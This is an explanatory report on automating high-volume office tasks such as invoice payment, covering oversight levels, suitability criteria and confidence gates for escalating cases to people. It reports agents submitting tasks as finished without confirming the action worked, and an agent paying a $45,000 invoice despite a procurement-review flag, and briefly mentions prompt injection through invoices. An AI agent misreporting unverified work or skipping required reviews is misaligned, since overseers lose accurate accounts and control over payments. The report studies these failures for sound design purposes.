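# Automating routine high-volume work: which tasks suit it, and what happens to human oversight

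## What an automated action loop is

An automated action loop is a system that repeatedly takes in a case, decides what to do with it, acts on the decision and moves to the next case, without a person approving each action. Organisations use such loops for office work with many similar cases, such as paying bills, forwarding messages and filing forms. Some loops follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Others use AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that choose their own steps. Both kinds act instead of only suggesting an action, so if a loop wrongly pays a bill or forwards a request, somebody has to notice and undo it.

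### One invoice through the loop

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents' errors back to the material they worked from, gives a worked example involving a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The example covers the middle of the case, and the steps before and after it are ordinary accounting practice.

The loop begins with intake, when an invoice arrives, typically attached to an email, and triggers the software. The software then reads the invoice, turning a PDF or a photograph into named fields (supplier, amount, order number, due date). A digit misread at this stage carries through to every later step. Next, the software decides what to do with the invoice. The agent in the example looked up the supplier in the company's database and found it approved, with a low risk rating. It also looked up the purchase order, the buyer's record of what it had agreed to buy, and found the same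 amount, $45,000. It concluded that the invoice had passed the three-way match, the standard test that an invoice, an order and a record of delivery all agree.

If the decision is to pay, the software instructs the bank. It should then check that the payment went through, because sending an instruction doesn't guarantee payment and the bank's reply can be unclear. The loop then records what it found and did, and moves to the next invoice. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists a separate agent for most of these steps, including capturing invoices, validating them against orders and contracts, checking for duplicates and executing payments.

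A case that the loop does not complete is called an exception and goes to a person. Many loops use a confidence gate for this, acting only when the estimated chance of being right is high enough. They are cautious because the two possible mistakes are not equally serious. In financial documents, according to *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), wrongly approving a value is a financial or compliance error, while sending a correct value to a reviewer only slightly reduces efficiency.

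The agent should have treated the $45,000 invoice as an exception. Instead, it followed the company's standard operating procedure, the written steps for handling such cases, which treated anything under $50,000 as standard. Company policy had changed in October 2024 to require a procurement department review for invoices above $25,000, but nobody had updated the procedure. The supplier's database entry carried a flag requiring the review, and the purchase order showed procurement approval as pending, but the procedure did not include checking the flag, and the agent ignored it. A hurried clerk might have made the same mistake, but an automated loop would repeat it for every invoice between $25,000 and $50,000 until someone corrected the procedure.

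### Reconciliation, routing and sorting

Three kinds of work recur in these loops. Reconciliation means comparing two records that should agree and accounting for any difference, such as checking a card statement against receipts. Routing means sending an item to whoever should deal with it, as a receptionist does with a phone call. Sorting means placing items into classes, as an email program does when it moves a message to the spam folder. Handling a single invoice can involve all three: routing the email to the people who pay suppliers, sorting the charge into a budget category, and reconciling the amount with the order.

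### Three forms of oversight

Under case approval, a person must agree before each action takes effect. For example, a clerk sees an invoice and the proposed payment, then clicks to approve it. Under supervision, the system pays by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under audit, someone checks completed payments, usually a sample of them. Most organisations start with case approval, but a system that needs approval for every case is not yet, strictly, an automated action loop.

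Engineers use a finer scale of ten levels of automation, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, restates the levels in plain words. The right-hand column below matches the levels to the three forms of oversight.

| Level | What the system does | Nearest form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
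| 1 | Offers no assistance | None needed: the person does the work |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, then a few, then one | None needed: the person decides and acts |
| 5 | Acts once the user approves | Case approval |
| 6 | Gives the user limited time to veto, then acts | Supervision |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the user | Supervision |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the user only on request | Audit |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the user only if the system judges it necessary | Audit |
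| 10 | Acts without human intervention | Audit, or nothing |

The match is loose at the higher levels. Level 7 amounts to supervision only if the user can still stop or reverse the action. The levels also describe how the machine and its user interact around the time of an action, so a company could thoroughly audit a loop that runs at level 10, or run one at level 8 and never ask to see anything.

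Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For example, a company may let software read and match every invoice unaided but require a signature before payment. This process is near the top of the scale for the first two stages and at level 5 for the last. An automated action loop has a high level at all four stages. In an early test of which tasks suit full automation, the FAA advised keeping high levels for tasks with relatively little uncertainty and risk, and letting the machine only make suggestions for riskier ones.

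The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected that a single scale from human control to computer control makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He drew two axes instead, so that a design can score high on both. A surgical robot, for instance, lets a surgeon make finer cuts. This leaves room for automating drudgery without losing oversight, but Shneiderman placed well-understood, predictable tasks, such as those of a car's automatic transmission, under high automation and low human control. Invoice matching seems closer to the transmission than to surgery. People might still control the loop as a whole, through its limits, off switch and records, after they have given up control of individual cases.

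In practice, organisations move between the forms. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-Tech automated part of its customer support. The software first recorded what human operators did. A model trained on those records then proposed the next step, and an operator had to approve any step that mattered to the customer, such as sending a message. Finally, the system carried out steps by itself when a second model scored them highly enough, though at first an operator still had to confirm the close of each session. Dropping that confirmation cut operators' active time from about 188 to 150 seconds per customer, with no statistically significant change in the quality of the outcome. This is a rare direct measurement of the time one compulsory approval takes. When monitoring detects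 a problem with one type of request, the system returns that type to case approval.

People don't have to approve each case or action separately. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from the AI company Anthropic, observes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests. Anthropic's coding product can instead show the whole plan for approval before anything happens, so the user judges the strategy and leaves the individual steps to the agent.

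### Why computers took routine tasks first

Loops of this kind are much older than language models. The standard account of where they took hold is *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, by the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003). To explain what computers do, they began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. A computer, like the loom, carries out stored instructions quickly and accurately, and the instructions have to specify what to do in each contingency. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their office examples are record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service, such as a bank teller's work.

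Autor and colleagues call a task routine if someone can state the rules for doing it, even if the task is hard. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is routine, though most people find it difficult. They classed reading the scrawl on a personal cheque as nonroutine because nobody at the time could state the rules for it, although most adults do it easily. They drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. Computers took over routine tasks first because those were the tasks people could write programs for, and as the price of computing collapsed, using the programs became cheaper than employing clerks.

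If this account is right, industries that started with more routine work should have adopted computers faster. Autor and colleagues found this pattern across 140 US industries. Industries with a routine share 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 percentage points higher in computer use in 1997. The routine share explained only about a tenth of the variation between industries, but the relation held up under many variations of the test.

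Two of their footnotes are especially useful for thinking about invoices. In one, they note that a machine need not do everything the person did. Cash machines took over many of the teller's functions without verifying signatures or making conversation. In the other, they cite Herbert Simon's remark that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. They cite it in connection with manual tasks, but it also applies to paperwork. A company that makes all its suppliers use one invoice form has done part of the automation before it buys any software.

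More tasks can be called routine now than in 2003. Back then, a standard operating procedure was often explicit enough for a clerk but not nearly explicit enough for a computer, because an instruction like "check that the description fits the order" needs a reader who understands it. An AI agent can work from the clerk's version. It therefore makes sense to call a task routine when it follows a procedure that someone could write down, whether for a person or a machine.

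### Scripts and agents

Before agents, the usual tool was robotic process automation (RPA), software that operates existing programs through their screens, as a person would. It takes data from one program, applies fixed rules and enters the result in another. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) explains that RPA is appealing because the company does not have to alter its old systems, and staff outside the IT department can build the robots from flowcharts.

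The drawback is that a script breaks easily when the interface changes. *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on handling exceptions in agents' work, gives the examples of a moved button and a renamed form field. The button is perhaps the weaker example, because RPA tools can now find a screen element by what it is rather than by its coordinates. A redesigned form is still a problem, because the script either stops, which is at least visible, or continues with the wrong data.

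Anthropic defines an agent as a model that directs its own process, in a cycle of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. The agent repeats this cycle within a single case, while the automated action loop runs from case to case. In Anthropic's example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit. The agent doesn't have the limit, so it asks for permission to look up the policy before trying again. A script would have needed a rule for that situation in advance.

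The same freedom lets an agent make errors that scripts do not. It can misread what the user wanted, or it can follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it is processing, which is called prompt injection. An RPA script is safe from prompt injection only because it does not understand the text it copies. The risk is a practical worry for a payments loop because invoices come from outside the company.

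*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compares a script with an agent at fetching breast-imaging reports from a laboratory's web portal. Both handled the same 69 patients, in two rounds a week apart. The script made the right decision on 98.9% of the exams listed there, and the agent on 96.5%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost nearly 19 cents.

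A script's errors can usually be traced to a specific rule. The script wrongly collected five documents because it sometimes picked the wrong frame on the page. The researchers corrected the rule and did not see the fault again. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, on the same patients, and the researchers could not explain why.

This result doesn't show that scripts are better in general. The portal's layout did not change during the trial, so the agent's supposed advantage in handling such changes was not tested, and the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a light and now dated model. Scripts and agents can also be combined. Schulz and colleagues used fixed code for the agent's filtering, downloading and duplicate checks. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how established RPA and workflow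 platforms now include blocks that call an AI agent, for instance to route a message to the right member of staff. An event or a schedule typically starts these workflows, which then run unattended.

### How far agents have come

Borovkov and colleagues report that the system at T-Tech completes 45% of customer-support sessions without an operator. Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported a broader test in *AGIBenchmark*, published in November 2026. They gave 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 24 invented tasks, from rebooking a train to fixing software. They ran the models on high-end personal computers and rented graphics cards, so the results are closer to a lower bound than to the best agents can do. Two models completed 22 of the tasks, and three completed none. Of the eight subject areas, the models did best in finance.

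Ten of the 15 models completed a three-way invoice match. Six of those ten failed when the record of the goods received was out of date at first and was corrected partway through. Each model had one attempt per condition, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

The more worrying result is that agents often failed to confirm whether an action had worked. In 12 tasks the agent had to change something in a system, and the researchers made the system give an unclear reply, as a bank might after a payment instruction. Sometimes the change had gone through and sometimes it had not. In 235 of the 310 runs with an unclear reply, the agent neither successfully looked up the state of the affected item nor successfully tried again, and in 214 of those 235 it submitted the task as finished anyway. In the 116 runs where the change had not gone through and the agent had neither checked nor retried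 successfully, it never reached the goal. Office workers gave a similar warning to the developers whose tool prompted *LegacyWorld* (2026), a test of agents on old Windows business software. They said that a successful demonstration is not enough when the work alters stored records.

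## What makes a routine task suitable for full automation

A routine task can still be unsuitable for full automation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the method Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used in 2018 to score 2,069 work activities for their suitability for machine learning. They combined 23 factors, including how routine an activity is, whether a machine can read the material, how much data exists and how much is at stake. All 23 counted equally, so high scores on some could make up for a failure on another. That is reasonable for ranking occupations, but it works less well for deciding whether to leave a task unattended, because one failing can be enough to rule that out. For example, a task with a million cases a year in perfect digital form may still need a person if each mistake could cause someone to lose their home.

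Eight properties matter most in deciding whether to fully automate a routine task: high volume, stable inputs, an easy and independent check, quick feedback, reversible actions, a small loss per error, errors that stay separate, and nobody with a motive to game the system.

### Volume and stable inputs

A loop costs money before it has handled a single case, because someone has to connect the software, test it and correct its early mistakes. The number of cases needed to recover that money is

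break-even number = set-up cost ÷ (human cost per case − automated cost per case)

Suppose a loop costs $60,000 to set up. A clerk costs $4 per invoice and the loop costs $1, including the average cost of its mistakes. The company saves $3 per invoice, so it breaks even after 20,000 invoices. That takes ten months at 2,000 invoices a month, but nearly 17 years at 100 a month, and the company will have replaced the software long before then.

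If one invoice in five is an exception that still goes to the clerk at the full $4, the average saving falls to $2.20 and the break-even number rises to about 27,300. Managers therefore watch the straight-through rate, the share of cases completed with no human action. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers, warns in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026) that a firm can raise its automation rate and still do worse if the system approves bad loans or pays claims it should refuse.

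The same arithmetic helps in choosing between a script and an agent. In the breast-imaging trial, the script cost nearly 16 cents less per report than the agent. If the script required an extra $1,600 of programming, the savings would cover that after about 10,000 reports. A clinic with a few hundred reports a year might sensibly choose the agent.

High volume favours automation only if the cases resemble each other. Payroll for salaried staff has stable inputs, since most of the names, fields and amounts are the same every month, whereas a faulty product or a price rise can bring in customer complaints unlike any the company has seen. Some of these unfamiliar cases become exceptions, which adds expense. The greater danger is that the system handles them wrongly but with high confidence, so its past accuracy no longer predicts how well it will perform. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini,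 Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the example of Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model systematically overvalued homes in a shifting market.

A company can make its inputs more stable by automating only part of the work. According to Wehmeyer, banks and insurers often start with a narrow group of straightforward cases and widen it as the agent proves accurate.

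### Checks and feedback

The three-way match is a quick, independent check because the order and the delivery record exist separately from the invoice. A summary of a customer's phone call has no such check, so someone would have to listen to the call to verify it, which may take longer than writing the summary did.

A check can easily lose its independence. A second AI model can check the first cheaply, but if both read the same smudged scan or learned the same error in training, they may give the same wrong answer. In the $45,000 invoice case, comparing amounts could not have revealed that the procedure was out of date.

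The check must also test for the mistakes the system actually makes. *FinVerify* (2026) examined 190 runs in which AI agents got finance questions wrong. Only two of the errors involved arithmetic, sign or an accounting identity (such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity), so software that only redid the sums would have caught about 1% of the failures. A check on the value also misses "right number, wrong account" errors, in which the figure is genuine but belongs to a different company, period or unit.

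Feedback is quick when somebody soon finds out whether a decision was right. If a loop sends an email to the wrong desk, that desk usually sends it back within a day or so, but if it approves a bad loan, the bank may not find out for years. The loop keeps handling cases in the meantime. At 1,000 cases a day, a fault that spoils 2% of them produces 20 bad decisions if feedback takes a day and 1,800 if it takes 90 days. Feedback can also be one-sided. Suppliers complain when a company underpays them, but not always when it overpays them.

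### What an error does

Sending money to a fraudster's account abroad is usually irreversible, unlike putting a message in the wrong folder. Companies can make some errors easier to reverse, for example by holding all payments until the evening so that they have a few hours to cancel a mistaken one. Wehmeyer wants changes to the logic of a process to be reversible too. If agents propose such changes, people should approve them and be able to undo them.

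Whether a task suits full automation depends on both the error rate and the loss per error. Suppose a loop gets 1% of its cases wrong. If it mislabels taxi receipts and each correction takes $5 of staff time, its errors cost an average of 5 cents per receipt. If it pays $45,000 invoices that it should have refused and the money can't be recovered, its errors cost an average of $450 per invoice, far more than a clerk's time. The loop is therefore accurate enough for the receipts but not for the invoices. A company can address this by capping the amount the loop may pay.

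Errors also differ in whether they stay separate. A loop that misreads the postcode on a parcel label sends one parcel astray, but a wrong balance entered in a ledger carries over into later balances. Errors can also share a cause, such as a wrong tax rate in a table that every case uses. With 10,000 cases and a 1% error rate, independent errors would produce about 100 wrong cases, and the total would rarely fall outside 80 to 120, so a company can budget for them. A shared cause might produce no errors for months and then 10,000 in a row. Loops can trigger one another too. In the Flash Crash of 2010, another of Catalini and colleagues' examples, trading algorithms reacted to a single large sell order, and buyers and sellers withdrew from US share markets within minutes.

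All of this assumes that errors are accidental. But the person who submits an expense claim, insurance claim or invoice profits from a wrong approval, whereas nobody gains much when a loop files a request to fix a light under the wrong building. A supplier who learns that invoices above $25,000 get a review can send two for $20,000 instead of one for $40,000. Loops are particularly exposed because they tend to respond the same way every time and an attacker can probe them with small, easy attempts. Accuracy measured on honest cases will overstate how well the loop handles dishonest ones.

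### Errors across a chain of steps

Most office tasks involve a series of steps, and small error rates compound across them. If a case needs 20 steps and the system gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get all 20 right in about 82% of cases (0.99^20), so nearly one case in five will contain a mistake. For 99% of cases to be right from start to finish, each step would need to be about 99.95% reliable.

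The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. If a check after each step caught and fixed nine in ten errors, the failure rate per step would fall to 0.1%, and about 98% of cases would finish correctly.

*Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models did well on basic calculations but that their accuracy dropped noticeably as the reasoning grew longer, though the models it tested are now dated. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) found that agents doing financial work often failed because errors in extracting, aligning and calculating data cascaded, even though their high-level reasoning was sound.

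Checking every step costs money, which gives firms a reason to build long chains with unchecked steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm in which a person checks only the last output of a chain of AI steps, at the same cost however long the chain is. Suppose a check costs $2, and a person would do one of the middle steps better than the AI. Giving that step to the person splits the chain in two, so the firm pays for the person's time and a second $2 check. Leaving it to the AI might add a 1% chance of failure. If redoing a failed case costs $20, that adds only 20 cents per case on average, so the firm leaves the step to the AI even though a person would do it better.

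Demirer and colleagues tested the idea using records of the work tasks people gave to the AI model Claude. AI-run steps were next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. A language model had ordered the steps for some of the tests, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had ordered. The saving depends on the final check catching mistakes from the middle of the chain, and that check could easily miss a figure taken from the wrong account.

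### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini and colleagues build a general theory around this tension between doing and checking. They give every task two costs. In the simplest version of their model, the formulas are:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power and stored knowledge

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ the checker's experience

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage it would otherwise pay. It can afford to check the work when verification costs less than its verification budget, the most it will spend to be sure of the result. For example, in arbitrary units, a wage of 60, a delay of 2 and experience of 6 give a verification cost of 20, which is within a budget of 30. Doubling the delay raises the cost to 40, which exceeds that budget.

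The delay in this formula is the time until it becomes clear whether a decision was right, not the time a checker spends reading. The reasoning is that whoever approves the decision is liable for it until then. A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment takes years to prove good or bad. The two tests divide work into four zones. The zone names are from Catalini and colleagues, and the examples are only illustrations.

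| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: matching invoices to orders | Runaway risk zone: approving long-term loans |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing a boiler | Pure tacit zone: grooming a successor to the chief executive |

In the model, the runaway risk zone tends to grow. More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, but it doesn't shorten the wait to find out whether a borrower will default. Future checkers may also have less experience if automation removes the work they would have trained on. A bank that lets an agent approve long-term loans saves on wages immediately and can point to fast decisions and satisfied applicants. The losses come years later and fall partly on other people. Catalini and colleagues conclude that deploying such a system unchecked can be rational for the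 firm even when it is bad for everyone else.

A task can leave the zone if its feedback speeds up, for instance because better records let a checker settle a question without waiting for the outcome. Stricter liability can also move a task out of the zone by giving the firm a reason to spend more on verification. Hiring better checkers is less certain to help. Experts check faster, but each check costs more if their pay rises more steeply than their speed.

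Nearly all of this is assumption and deduction. Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and they do not estimate how much work falls into each zone. Their conclusion that automation outruns human checking follows largely from formulas that let computing power, but not experience, grow without limit. They also assume that an AI checker shares many of the faults of the AI it checks. Their real examples, Zillow Offers and the Flash Crash, illustrate the theory but do not test it.

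The production equation assumes that AI labour adds nothing to useful output if nobody can affordably verify it. This especially undervalues the automation of office work. A spam filter, for example, is worth having even if nobody ever checks the spam folder, as long as its mistakes are few and minor. The zones are most useful for tasks where errors have serious consequences, and identifying those tasks requires the other properties on the list.

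### When partial automation is cheaper

Even a task whose results can be checked reliably may not be worth automating completely. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats automation as a choice of accuracy level. A firm can pay for a rough system and have people finish the work, or pay more for a system that matches the people. Better accuracy takes more data, more training and larger models, and each addition improves the system less than the one before. The last few points of accuracy can therefore cost more than the labour they save, and then it is cheapest to automate only part of the task and keep some staff.

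Li and colleagues estimate how much labour an AI of a given accuracy saves by measuring how much uncertainty it removes. An item that could belong to any of 500 equally likely classes starts with about 6.2 units of uncertainty (the natural logarithm of 500). Suppose that human workers, who also make mistakes, normally leave 0.2 units unresolved, and that the AI leaves 1.7. The AI removes 4.5 of the 6.0 units that the workers would remove, so by this measure it saves 75% of the labour. It saves 100% when it leaves no more uncertainty than the workers do.

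Li and colleagues estimated the costs for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, by training image classifiers under 80 settings. For a task with two classes, a small system replaced 80% of the labour. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times the size replaced 91%. For a task with 500 classes, the same expansion raised the share from 35% to 75%. They then applied the results to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, using a late-2023 survey of 3,778 people about how often workers make errors in them.

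| Who shares one system | Pay worth automating fully | Pay worth automating partly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own | 2.4% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| The whole economy shares one per task | 95.8% | 3.8% | 99.6% |

The percentages are shares of the pay for work that computer vision could technically do. Even in the shared case, that comes to less than 4% of all US pay.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the lasting outcome rather than just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only where each firm builds its own system. When firms share the cost, full automation is the better option almost everywhere. The two rows differ because the break-even calculation spreads the set-up cost over one firm's cases when it builds alone, and over all the firms' cases when they share. Companies that rent AI agents from a supplier are probably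 closer to the shared case, although each firm still has to pay to connect an agent to its own records.

Even when firms within an industry group share a system, simple tasks are automated more than complex ones. In the model, nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners, whose tasks involve at most 15 classes each, is automated, and almost all of it fully. Zoologists identifying animals must distinguish 250 or more classes, and less than half of their visual work is automated, none of it fully.

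Li and colleagues estimated what would be profitable to automate, but did not observe firms doing it. They assume that AI and human labour are perfect substitutes. They also assume that people's working time is proportional to the remaining uncertainty, based mainly on laboratory studies of reaction and reading times. Their estimates leave out any benefit from a system that is more accurate than people. The principle of rising costs probably applies to office work better than the percentages do.

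### Is checkability now more important than routineness?

Catalini and colleagues argue that the distinction between measurable and non-measurable work has replaced the one between routine and non-routine work. In their view, a firm no longer has to specify how to do a task as long as it can verify the result. The best support for this comes from tasks that are easy to specify or easy to verify, but not both. Nobody can write down a procedure for discovering a new mathematical proof, but a reader or a program can confirm that a proof is correct. A phone-call summary can follow a fixed template, and an AI model can write it, but checking it takes a lot of work, so it is less safe to leave to a machine than the proof.

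Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They were asking whether AI can automate AI research, and their first evidence is that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Research is both hard to check and far from routine, so this result doesn't establish which property held the agents back.

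Measurement may also exaggerate the gap. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that researchers can specify precisely and grade automatically. Progress on other tasks is therefore harder to see. The essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models from a three-year span. The models improved steadily, but the earliest attempts were so poor that a check would have had nothing to grade. The task would have looked uncheckable then because the models were too weak.

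In office work the two properties are hard to separate. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) scored nearly 18,000 tasks on how easily an AI system could learn them by trial and error. The score depends on eight features, including how reliably someone can verify the result and how soon feedback arrives. Data entry keyers scored highest, with 76 out of 100, and payroll clerks, order clerks and insurance claims clerks were also in the top ten. These are all classic routine jobs, but the features tend to rise and fall together, and one of them, how much the cases vary, is close to a measure of routineness. The scores also came from AI models, not from observed automation, though three different models produced very similar rankings.

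Employment data so far do little to show which tasks suit full automation. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scored US job tasks by how much they involve carrying out work rather than judging it, and found that this measure is distinct from routineness. It found only weak evidence that AI adoption has affected employment differently depending on where work falls on this scale.

The claim seems right about what a company can safely leave unattended but too strong as a general rule. AI agents can now do much work that nobody could have programmed, so whether a task is routine is a weaker guide to what machines can do than it used to be. Routine work is still easier to check, because a written procedure often defines the right answer. The three-way match, for example, is both an instruction to the clerk and a test of the result.

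### Five common tasks

The scores below are judgements about a typical large company. They are not totalled because a single "no" can outweigh several "yes" scores. Invoice payment has the best check of the five tasks, but it also attracts fraud, so it needs payment limits that message routing doesn't. Sorting job applications scores badly on almost every criterion, even though it can follow a written procedure.

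| Property | Paying matched invoices | Routing customer messages | Sorting expenses into budget categories | Paying small insurance claims | Screening job applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High volume | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Stable inputs | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Cheap, independent check | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Quick feedback | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
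| Reversible actions | Partly | Yes | Yes, until the accounts close | Partly | Partly |
| Small loss per error | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Errors stay separate | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| No motive to game | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |

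## How a loop decides which cases to pass to a person

None of the five tasks in the table above has a "yes" for every property, so a loop that performs them has to leave some cases to a person. A company can define some of these cases in advance, such as invoices that exceed a payment limit or fail the three-way match. Other cases look ordinary but could still go wrong, so the loop needs an estimate of how likely that is and a rule for when to escalate (hand the case to a person instead of acting).

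### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the loop's answer is wrong, L the loss if a wrong answer takes effect, r the cost of one review and m the share of errors that the reviewer misses. Acting alone costs pL on average. A review costs r every time, plus an average of pmL for the errors that get past the reviewer. Review is therefore cheaper when r + pmL is less than pL, which rearranges to

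p > r ÷ (L × (1 − m))

Suppose a review costs $2, an error costs $50 and the reviewer misses one error in five. The loop should escalate any case whose chance of error is above 2 ÷ (50 × 0.8), or 5%. If the reviewer misses three errors in five, that threshold doubles to 10%. The loop should send fewer cases to a careless reviewer because each review prevents less harm. For a case with a 10% chance of error, acting alone costs $5 on average. Sending it to the careful reviewer lowers the average to $3, including the cost of the review, while sending it to the careless one leaves it at $5.

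The idea predates AI agents. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer, an ability known as the reject option. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates the rule: if an error costs 1, the system should decline when the probability of its most likely answer is no higher than 1 minus the cost of declining. In the example, declining costs $2 and an error costs $50, so the cost of declining is 0.04 of the cost of an error, and the system should answer only when it is more than 96% likely to be right. The formula above gives the same result for a reviewer who misses nothing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know which side of the threshold a case is on, not its exact probability. If the threshold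 is 80%, the system treats cases at 88% and 96% the same way.

The formula assumes that reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one. If the careful reviewer does this to 2% of correct answers, the threshold rises from 5% to about 7.3%. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases under review. They tested this with a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. The model alone was right on 92.7% of days. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

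*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) adds a limit on reviewers' time to a similar rule. When there are too few reviewers, it is best to have them check the cases where a review saves the most money, which are not always the cases most likely to be wrong. With the careful reviewer, checking a $10 receipt that has a 30% chance of being a total loss saves 40 cents on average, while checking a $5,000 invoice with a 2% chance saves $78.

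### Coverage and accuracy

A stricter confidence gate makes the automated answers more accurate but lowers its coverage, the share of cases that pass, so people have more cases to handle. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured this trade-off on about 10,700 questions with known answers. The language model they tested answered 81% correctly. They trained a small scoring model to estimate whether each answer was right from the language model's internal state just after answering. At a score threshold where 95% of the passing answers were correct, 62% of all answers passed.

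The table applies their results to a loop with 10,000 cases a day.

| Accuracy required of automated cases | Cases automated | Errors among them | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate (81%) | 10,000 | 1,900 | 0 |
| 90% | 8,550 | 855 | 1,450 |
| 95% | 6,210 | 310 | 3,790 |
| 97% | 3,820 | 115 | 6,180 |

At the 95% setting, reviewers receive about 3,790 cases a day, and roughly 1,600 of them, more than two in five, are wrong. If reviewers miss one error in five, about 320 get past them. With the 310 that passed the gate, that makes about 630 wrong cases a day, so the whole process is about 94% accurate. At three minutes per case, the reviews would take about 190 hours, a full day's work for 24 people.

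The review rule helps decide whether to tighten the gate further. Moving from 95% to 97% sends another 2,390 cases to people, and those cases contain about 195 errors, or 8%. That rate is above the 5% threshold for the careful reviewer but below the 10% threshold for the careless one. At the costs used earlier, the extra reviews cost $4,780 and prevent about $7,800 of losses if the reviewers are careful, or $3,900 if they are careless.

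These figures come from a model with 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. About 98% of the questions required finding an answer in a given passage, which is simpler than deciding whether to pay an invoice. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but they might not be any easier to identify. The coverage figures seem sound for this kind of question, since they hardly changed when Alves and Vermeersch chose the threshold using nine-tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest. T-Tech's customer-support system uses the same kind of gate.

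### Why calibration is not enough

A score is calibrated when stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so that cases scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. A calibrated score can still fail to separate right cases from wrong ones. If a loop gets 81% of its cases right and scores every case 0.81, the score is perfectly calibrated, but a gate set at 0.80 lets every case through and a gate set at 0.82 sends every case to a person.

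A gate also needs a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking. Alves and Vermeersch compared several scores on ranking, calibration error (the average gap between score and accuracy) and coverage.

| Source of the score | Ranking | Calibration error | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
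|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model that reads the internal state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% |
| Best scoring model that reads only the text | 0.80 | 0.30 | 22.7% |
| Probability the model gave to the words of its answer | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% |
| Same model, asked separately to grade the answer | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Confidence the model stated with its answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% |

The model's stated confidence was among the best-calibrated scores, but it was useless for deciding which answers to pass to a person. No confidence threshold produced a set of answers that was even 90% accurate. The score took only eight different values across all the answers, most of them close to the model's average accuracy, much like the constant score of 0.81.

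The best gate, by contrast, was poorly calibrated because its scores were too low, which is easy to fix. Alves and Vermeersch rescaled the scores without changing their order, and the calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.006. However, rescaling cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one that has the same score.

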